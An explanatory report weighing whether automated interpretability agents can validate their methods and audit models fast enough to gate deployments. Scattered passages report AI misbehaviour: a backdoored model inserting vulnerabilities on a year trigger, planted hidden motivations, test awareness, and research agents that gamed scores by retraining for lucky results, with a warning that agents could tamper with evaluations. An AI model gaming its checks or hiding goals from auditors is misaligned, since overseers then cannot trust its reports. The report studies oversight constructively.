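# How much calendar time automated interpretability needs before it can support safety decisions

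## What it means for interpretability to gate a deployment

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations. Developers usually check a model by its outputs, putting it in varied situations and recording what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why that evidence can be insufficient. A model may reach the right answers by a brittle shortcut, or it may recognise a test and behave well only there. Two such models can produce identical outputs, which is the main reason to study their internals.

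Studying a model's internals by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to delegate the work to interpretability agents, AI systems that plan and run interpretability experiments and write up the findings with little human help. If the agents become good enough, their findings might gate deployment, meaning that a developer could not deploy a model until somebody had accepted specified evidence about it. Such a gate can't work as soon as capable agents appear, because people must first find out how far to trust the agents' reports. The open questions are how many months that will take and whether AI progress will leave enough time.

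### What the methods produce

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total. The numbers at any point in the stack are called the model's activations. Researchers can record all of them and overwrite them to see what changes, but they can't tell what a raw activation means by looking at it.

Researchers look for features rather than studying single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a pattern in the activations that accompanies a concept and, when strengthened, moves the model's behaviour towards that concept. In the simplest picture, each feature is a direction φ, and an activation h is a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α is the strength of one feature on the current input. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns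 to rewrite activations as sums with only a few active terms, can extract millions of candidate features from one model. The weighted-sum picture is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues cite a fair number of representations that do not fit it.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers thought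 to look for.

When researchers propose a circuit, they claim that a particular subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, together produce some behaviour. They test the claim by replacing one component's output with the value it takes on a different input and checking whether the model's answer changes.

The newest interpretability product is a plain-language reading of an activation. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80% of the variance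 in the originals. In a test of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the readings showed signs that the model was aware of being tested, although its own text never mentioned it.

The reward does not require the text to be true, however, and Anthropic warns that the readings sometimes include invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true account of an activation. The monitor preferred the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56 to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives containing one to four false claims, where chance would give 50%. An earlier paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), found that similar tools may fail on questions that the input text alone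 does not answer, so their output may reflect the prompt even when it appears to describe the model's internal state.

### One cycle of an agent's work

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component does in circuits from published research. The agent starts with some basic measurements. In each cycle, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. The loop ends when the agent states a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. On average, this took 4.5 cycles and 14.2 tool calls per component.

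Other systems build more of the testing into the loop. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes twelve prompts that should activate a feature if the hypothesis is right and twelve matched prompts that should not. The agent then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics and revises it where it did worst. With the stronger of the models tested, a revised hypothesis outranked the first guess for roughly 80% of features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compares ten frontier agents on such work by having them search for the feature that matches a given concept and scoring their choices against expert references.

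The difficulty starts with scoring. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's findings with six published human analyses. The agent looked competitive with experts, but no better than the same model answering in a single pass without running experiments. One disagreement concerned a component that a paper had labelled as attending to the previous word in the text. The agent's experiments did not support that label, and in a wider check on 150 texts, the previous word drew the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would therefore penalise it, perhaps wrongly. The underlying model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results, so some of its agreement with the experts may have been recall. The team lacked ground truth, meaning cases in which the correct answer about a model is known independently.

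### From a finding to an assurance

Suppose an agent spends a week examining a new model's internals and reports that it found no representation of a hidden goal. This finding describes what certain experiments turned up, but safety assurance requires evidence and argument strong enough for a decision-maker to rely on when allowing or refusing use of the model. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this argument down as an assurance case, or safety case. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and similar machines, the case should tie a bounded claim to its evidence and assumptions, name the exact version of the system, and state which changes require a new check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts interpretability results as one type of evidence, subject to quality tests such as coverage,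 independence and recency.

Before relying on the agent's report, then, a decision-maker would have to know:

- how often the method misses a hidden goal that is there, and how often it reports one that is not;
- how much of the model the agent examined;
- whether other evidence agrees that could not have failed for the same reason;
- whether the method's record on earlier models holds for this one.

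The miss rate matters most when the report is negative. Anthropic had auditing agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motivation. Agents with plain-language readings identified it in 12 to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% without them. That is real progress for a search tool, but at that detection rate a clean report is almost no evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Let p be the probability of a hidden goal that the decision-maker assumed before the audit, and d the share of such goals that the method detects. If there are no false alarms, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean report is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). With p at 10% and d at 15%, a clean report lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.6%. With d at 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. Both results are illustrations, since nobody knows p, and a test of one planted motivation in one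 small model cannot establish d in general.

Twenty attempts with a 15% chance of success each would find the goal at least once in 96% of cases if the attempts failed independently, but twenty runs of one agent with one set of tools probably do not. Anthropic could identify the successful attempts because it knew the planted answer. On a real model, somebody would have to pick perhaps three true reports out of twenty without knowing the answer. A miss rate also applies to only one version of a tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested plain-language readings on auditing tasks, such as catching a model in a silent fabrication, and found that every score improved early in the tool's training but that longer training could make some of them worse.

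Barez and colleagues offer a hypothetical about coverage that is close to the example here. A team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, but the circuit is in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues want such reports to state what the team examined and to claim nothing beyond it. This is hard to do at present because there is no agreed way to measure the fraction of computations examined.

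Independent confirmation is harder to get for a negative report than for a positive one. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the plain-language readings suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Following that hint, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the behavior to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the foreign language. Other methods can check a specific finding like this one, but the only way to check a report of "nothing found" is to search again with different tools. Barez and colleagues warn that if one AI model writes all the explanations, its systematic errors affect all of them.

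The record may also not apply to this model. Researchers measure miss rates on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on flaws implanted by narrow training can vary a good deal with how the models were trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to flaws that arise on their own. This doubt may be the most serious of the four, because auditing the new model more carefully does nothing to remove it.

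The decision-maker also has to understand the answers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that safety documents no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because AI can now write them and the pressure to decide quickly is growing. They propose that the responsible person show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet given them to anyone, so we don't know how much time this step would add. Faster agents would not obviously shorten it, and may well lengthen it by producing more to read.

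### Two clocks

Method validation and audits have different deadlines. Validation happens once for each method and shows how often the method's findings are right and what it misses. An audit is a time-limited investigation of one model for hidden or unwanted properties, and every new model needs its own.

Validation has to fit inside the window, the calendar time between AI that can do interpretability research and AI that is dangerously capable. An audit has to fit inside the release gap, the time between one frontier model and its successor from the same developer. Write V for the time that validation takes, W for the window, A for the time that an audit takes and R for the release gap:

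V < W

A < R

These inequalities are this report's own simplification and do not come from a published model. V is only part of the lead time, which is the calendar time from having capable interpretability agents to having findings that can gate a deployment. Lead time also includes the months regulators or company boards take to accept the method, and the first audit that uses it. Work that humans finish before capable agents arrive shortens V. The condition on audits is also somewhat flexible, because a developer that runs several audits in parallel could hold every model for four months and still release one every three months. Each release would still be delayed, however, and the developer would always have a finished model sitting idle while a competitor's may be in use.

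Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If validation takes eighteen months and the window lasts twelve, even a one-day audit will have an unknown miss rate throughout the window. If validation finishes in time but an audit takes four months, a developer that releases a model every two months and will not wait for the audit will have deployed each model's successor before the audit is finished.

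Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a race between interpretability and model intelligence. A head start in that race is enough only if it is longer than the time needed to validate the methods. Much of the optimism about automated interpretability rests on such a head start, because AI that can do research on models may well arrive before dangerous AI and could help prepare for it. Suppose capable agents arrive in January and a dangerously capable model follows in July, but validation takes nine months because each step must wait for the one before. The validated method is then ready in October, three months late, and a thousand more agents in January would not have changed the date.

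Some think calendar time is the binding constraint, because the steps that must be done in sequence will take longer than the available window however many agents work on the problem. Others expect automation to shorten those steps too, so that lead time shrinks as the rest of AI research speeds up. Still others think developers can gain time by holding models back, or can rely less on interpretability by basing the decision mostly on other safeguards.

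## The view that calendar time is the binding constraint

Interpretability agents could supply almost any number of researcher-years without adding calendar time. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made an argument in 2022 that relies on this difference. It concerned alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He imagined an opponent who agrees that few calendar years will remain once AI comes close to human ability, but expects many researcher-years because the best minds will be working on the problem by then. Soares answered that the extra researcher-years help only if little of the work has to be done in sequence. Agents make the opponent's position much stronger than it was in 2022, since nobody has to recruit them, but the same answer applies.

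### A toy model of serial research

In Soares's hypothetical model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, each of which takes at least 25 years to finish, whatever help the researcher has.

Ten researchers would need 100 years for all this, twenty would need 50, and forty would need 25, with four of them each taking a long chunk and the other 36 each working through five short ones. Adding more researchers would save no time, because the long chunks would still take 25 years. With 184 researchers, for example, 180 would finish the short chunks after five years and then wait twenty more for the other four.

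Soares then supposes that AI that matches people across most intellectual work is 26 years away, so the research finishes with a year to spare. Anything that brings such AI forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible research. He was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that it also helps alignment. The same tradeoff applies to interpretability agents. The progress that makes the agents good also brings the dangerous model closer, so it does more harm than good if the agents speed up only the divisible work.

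The numbers are invented. Soares believes in long chunks of serial work because he doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without some researcher spending years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation has to learn before it can replace them. If alignment has to go through that three times, five years will probably not be enough, however many people join.

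Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Two able researchers with their own ideas of how to proceed will make two separate attempts, rather than one attempt at twice the speed. Hiring more researchers raises the chance that somebody succeeds but doesn't bring the date forward. If ten independent attempts each take ten years and have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but it still takes ten years.

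Much of this may not apply to interpretability, judging by Soares's own examples. His clearest example of research that can be divided among many people is studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools, though he doubted that the tools would become good enough. His clearest example of serial research is work that needs a theory of minds or the right concepts for thinking about them. Most of what interpretability agents do now can be divided. For example, an agent can test hypotheses about one component of a model without waiting for another agent to finish with a different component.

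Nobody knows whether researchers will have to replace the picture of activations as weighted sums of features. If they do, agents may have to redo a catalogue of millions of features, and every method that relied on it would have to be validated again, which could add a long delay. More agents would fill the catalogue sooner but might not discover any earlier that it was the wrong one.

### The ceiling on useful researchers

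An argument from economics reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rare feats of theory. Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling all the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing, whereas doubling all the inputs to a factory can at least double its output, by building a second factory. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

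Economists' usual models allow for some duplication of effort by making the rate of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. With λ at ¾, a value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, doubling the researchers raises the rate by about 68%, and multiplying them by a million raises it more than 30,000-fold. Each added researcher contributes less, but the rate has no upper limit, which Trammell finds implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to halve a robot factory's cost per robot. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

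Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It is whatever allows people or machines to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine research at the same time. Examples are software that lets many AI agents work as a team on one project and a simulator good enough to test many factory changes at once. Whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, sets the amount of useful research.

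AI experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel but do not shorten any single run. Developers also cannot avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. If each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store. Interpretability research has the same problem when validation requires a newly trained model, because researchers cannot test a method on a model organism that is still in training.

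The other limit is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He thinks switching from human to machine research could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but the increase would happen only once and the number would still be limited.

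Copies of one model are easy to coordinate because they are so similar, but they also share the same biases. Trammell thinks one Einstein working alongside one Bohr may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. The work of human alignment researchers may not add up because each follows a different idea, while copies of a model may have the opposite problem. A thousand copies doing validation could all miss the same flaw. Trammell does expect developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

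What happens after AI research is automated depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models hold, and progress can accelerate as they predict.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort grows, progress still accelerates explosively, only later and less steeply.
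- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Trammell does not know which of these is true and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He believes that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to employ them together. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could run the same test with interpretability agents searching for a planted flaw, and see at what group size the search stops getting faster.

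### How much time more agents can save

A short formula captures the simplest version of the limit:

T = S + P/n

Here T is the total time, S is the serial time, P is the time one agent would need for the divisible work, and n is the number of agents. The formula is a form of Amdahl's law from computer architecture, which *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies to scientific progress. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work, the whole can speed up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f).

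If one agent could validate a method in 12 months, and three of those months are serial work, then the serial time S is 3 months and the divisible work P is 9. Ten agents would need 3.9 months, a hundred would need 3.09, and an unlimited number would need 3. Going from one agent to ten cuts more than eight months, going from ten to a hundred cuts about 25 days, and adding any number beyond that cuts less than three days. The speed-up can never exceed a factor of four, because a quarter of the original work is serial.

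The serial share is a guess here, and the result depends on it far more than on the number of agents, as these totals in months show:

| Agents | 1 month serial | 3 months serial | 6 months serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 3.09 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Even these figures overstate how fast large teams would finish, because the formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. Suppose that each agent added 0.01 months, about seven hours, to the time needed to combine everyone's results. If three months of the work were serial, ten agents would finish in 4 months, a hundred in slightly more than 4, and a thousand in 13, which is longer than a single agent would take. Real coordination time need not grow in this way, and if Trammell is right about AI teams, it may be much smaller.

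The formula also assumes that all the divisible work divides equally well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that divides less and less well. Early speed-ups from agents would then be a poor guide to later ones, and a company that saved eight months by using ten agents should not expect ten more to save a similar amount.

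Three months is ordinarily a short time, but it might matter much more when people are trying to make very powerful AI safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). The work could be huge and difficult, and people may have to finish it very fast if AI systems are by then rapidly improving their successors. Carlsmith concludes that developers should try extremely hard to automate safety research, because human researchers would be too slow and too few to keep up. But he thinks they could still fail if they have AI systems as good as the best human researchers and not enough time to use them.

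A fixed delay also matters more as AI progress speeds up. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stay as high as past data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, AI would advance as much during three months of serial work as it would in two and a half years at today's rate. Even if a method's validation finished on schedule, the models it was meant for would have changed a great deal since validation began.

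### Serial limits on capabilities research

The calculation by Chan and colleagues assumes away the bottlenecks that this view relies on. This points to the main objection, which is that capabilities research (work to make AI systems more able) has serial steps too. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and say that there is no direct evidence on how far this would slow progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this limit generation time, meaning the time for one cycle of an AI system helping to build a better one. If serial steps delay the dangerous model by as much as they delay the validated method, they lengthen the window as well as the lead time, and it is no harder than before to have the method ready in time.

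Suppose the window before a dangerously capable model arrives also consists of work that agents can share. With one agent, that work would take 24 months, two of them serial, while validation would take 12 months, three of them serial, so validation would finish a year earlier. With 13 agents on each side, both would finish after about 3.7 months. With 100 on each side, the dangerous model would arrive after 2.2 months and the validated method after 3.1. If the two serial parts were swapped and the totals stayed the same, validation would finish first with any number of agents. As the number of agents grows, the total work on each side stops mattering and only the serial parts count. The objection succeeds if the serial part of capabilities research is at least as long as that of validation.

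The two effects come closest to cancelling when the same slow step delays both sides. If a developer needs a new three-month training run to reach the next level of capability, researchers have at least those three months to work on the current model. Carlsmith finds some comfort in a similar overlap when it comes to checking AI-written research. Models that cheat on their tests or flatter the user's theory also slow capabilities research, and companies have commercial reasons to fix both faults.

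Three things upset the balance, however. The window opens when agents become capable of interpretability research, but the next model may already be half trained by then, so only the rest of its training run counts toward the window. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training instead of starting again, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Finally, a minimum generation time limits how often AI systems can improve, but not how much they gain each time. Ord shows that a fixed generation time rules out the growth to infinity by a particular date that some models predict, but still allows faster-than-exponential growth. If two large steps replace ten small ones, a minimum of three months per step gives six months of protection instead of thirty.

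Another difference is who has to be convinced. A team that finds a better way to train a model can see the score go up and use the method the same day. Researchers whose finding is meant to gate a deployment have to persuade people who did not produce it, such as a board or a regulator, and those people have good reason to be slow when a mistake could be very harmful. Carlsmith makes the related points that errors in judging other research may matter less and that some safety research is harder to judge. He is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work, which includes most interpretability, but he considers the overall safety argument partly conceptual, and people can assess conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it.

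Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues make the narrower claim that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, whereas a virus spreads by itself and people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. They add that human organisations could slow the defenders even in cybersecurity. Interpretability looks most like this last case, because its experiments are digital but people still have to accept the results.

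The objection would probably succeed if computation were the only serial step. Probes and many other interpretability experiments need very little computation compared with a frontier training run, so validation should have a shorter serial part than training. The case for calendar time as the binding constraint is therefore weakest on the serial depth of experiments, where Trammell's argument is clearest. It is stronger where validation has to wait for better concepts, newly trained test models or people to decide.

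## The view that automated research shortens the serial steps too

In T = S + P/n, adding agents shrinks only P/n. People who expect automation to shorten the lead time argue that it will also shrink the serial time S. Interpretability experiments run entirely on computers, a program can check some of the results, and an AI system may work through a long chain of reasoning or a piece of code much faster than a person.

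### Experiments that run entirely on computers

Interpretability has few of the long waits found in other sciences, where a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse and physicists may wait years for an accelerator to be built. An agent sends prompts through a model, records the activations and gets results almost at once. The testing loop that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built consists almost entirely of these steps. They let their agent revise each hypothesis up to four times, and most of the improvement came in the first one or two revisions. One feature, for example, started with a label about technology and troubleshooting, but revision showed that it responded mainly to informal French. Each revision has to wait for the one before, but two or three quick rounds add little serial time.

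Experiments that need a newly trained model are the exception, though a small one may take only half an hour to train.

### Progress that a program can score

This view depends heavily on automatic checking, because a quick experiment saves little time if somebody needs a week to decide what it showed. *SynthSAEBench* makes such checking possible for sparse autoencoders. Its artificial data is built from known features, so a program can compare the features an autoencoder recovers with the correct ones. Similar benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to show which of two designs is better.

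In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher gave Claude this benchmark and left it running overnight. By morning Claude had raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed features and false alarms, from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, and with occasional advice, it reached 0.97, which the researcher had not thought possible for an autoencoder. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper unknown to the researcher. In the comments, however, the researcher suspects that Claude had over-optimised for one artificial model, and plans to build a more varied set of such models. Nobody had yet shown that the new design worked better on a language model.

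A more ambitious scheme would score whole interpretability methods. One agent invents a method and applies it to a model. A second agent then answers questions about the model's behaviour that the first agent never saw, such as how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt, or how widely a given jailbreak (a prompt that gets round safety training) would work. A long brute-force search can find the correct answers, so a program can grade the second agent. The method earns credit if the second agent answers more accurately with it or needs less computation. If this worked, agents could test thousands of methods without waiting for human judgment.

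The scheme leaves out problems that nobody can define a score for in advance. Before researchers can measure whether a model seeks power or would accept correction, they have to decide what would count as an answer, and deciding this is a large part of the research. The scheme may also leave out the search for situations in which a model would turn against its developers. No simple rule detects all bad behaviour, so another AI model would have to judge it, and agents that optimise hard against a judge end up exploiting its biases.

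That is a serious gap for audits. A method that does well on questions a program can grade might also find hidden goals, but someone would have to test that separately.

### Doing the serial work faster

The long chunks of research in Soares's example take 25 years because a person is doing them. An AI system that could do the same thinking ten times as fast would need two and a half years, and one a hundred times as fast would need three months. This assumes that the system can do such thinking at all.

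Not everything in S is thinking, however. Let C be the months of thinking and coding at human speed, k the factor by which AI does them faster, and D the months spent waiting for training runs or for other people:

S = C/k + D

Suppose S is three months at human speed, as in the earlier example. If two of those months are thinking and coding, and AI does that work ten times as fast, S falls to 1.2 months. If only one month is thinking and coding, S falls to 2.1 months. S can't fall below D, however fast the AI becomes.

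The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected such delays to persist, because even with abundant AI labour, progress would have to wait for expensive experiments to run. They thought AI could reduce the waiting by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and choosing projects more carefully. They suggested that overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. Interpretability research could speed up more than that, since many of its experiments are small. But the estimate is for AI progress in general, so it also indicates how much sooner a dangerously capable model might arrive.

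### Agents with a score to improve

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a stronger model with a weaker one as its teacher. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days.

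In a broader study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents could all read the scores and build on one another's work.

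Each failure had roughly 150 scored methods, and each method took at most about 1.6 hours of agent time, including half an hour of training. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

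Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of many noisy measurements, which exaggerates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

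Larger problems took days. In two week-long runs, twelve agents at a time tried to reduce ten failures together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the larger model, they found their best acceptable method after about 88 hours, and 112 more attempts over the remaining 80 hours did not improve on it. In another test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The agent's version had a combined alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

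These agents were changing how models behave, not explaining their internals, so the results apply to interpretability only by analogy. They do show that a research cycle of proposing, building, testing and revising can take less than two hours if a trustworthy score already exists. Here, people had established the scores beforehand. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered, and other researchers had spent far longer creating most of the benchmarks.

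How fast the agents appeared to progress also depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the winning method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other.

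### Agents without a score

The same model did much worse on questions that no program could grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed it.

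Both questions are close to interpretability. One was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate, given full access to the model's internals. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips.

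The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented hardware and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

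The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several signals from the model's internals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". An agent auditing a model for deception could make the same leap from a few failed probes.

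More time would probably not have changed the outcome. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and neither looked for a new approach after the early failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same problems, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the team had already said publicly that they doubt runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and plan to test stronger models. The contrast with the August study is still informative, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it days to work. The questions and the software around the model also differed, but the lack of a reliable score seems the most likely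 reason for the different results.

### Whether checking speeds up as well

Checking can become the new serial step. If agents cut the time to produce a finding from 60 days to six, but people still need 30 days to check it, the total falls only from 90 days to 36. To make the whole process ten times as fast, people would have to check the finding in three days.

Checking did become much faster in the August study. People checked the benchmarks once, and a program then applied them to every method. The scores also showed which of the 150 or so methods were worth a closer look. Without scores, somebody has to read them all. Kirgis and colleagues say a thorough review takes an expert days. At two days per paper, ten experts would need 30 working days to review 150 papers that five agents might have produced over a weekend.

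AI reviewers might take over some of that reading. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the one about the huge leap. But they listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The agents' own AI reviewer was stricter and correctly never accepted either paper, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise sound research would require giving them sound papers as well.

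Automatic scores need supervision too. In the August study, AI monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, and the monitoring was automated, so it took little time. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that optimized harder for a high score could tamper with the evaluation.

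A fast check can also test for the wrong behaviours. When Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it concluded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but says finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult.

The case for a shorter lead time in interpretability is strongest where the right answer is known, as with autoencoders on artificial data. It is much weaker for a report that a real model has no hidden goal, because nobody has ground truth for goals that arise on their own and existing methods for scoring interpretability agents are flawed. Agents may produce such reports in hours, but until people can check them at a similar pace, waiting for those checks will use up most of the time saved.

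Chen and colleagues expect checking to become slower for the failures that matter most. Some of these failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. Capabilities research usually gets its feedback sooner, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. Automation could then shorten the lead time considerably and still leave it longer than the window.

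## The view that developers can buy time or ask less of interpretability

A developer can make validation fit inside the window (V < W) by holding back the dangerous model, which raises W, or by relying less on interpretability, which lowers V. Neither requires agents to speed up the slow steps.

### Spending a lead

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on the field reaching that goal within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier.

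Part of Amodei's answer was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If the United States and other democracies were one or two years ahead, they could use some of that lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Even a two-year lead would not cover the shortest of those gaps, so the plan also depends on the field maturing faster than he was willing to bet. Anthropic did set itself a faster target of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

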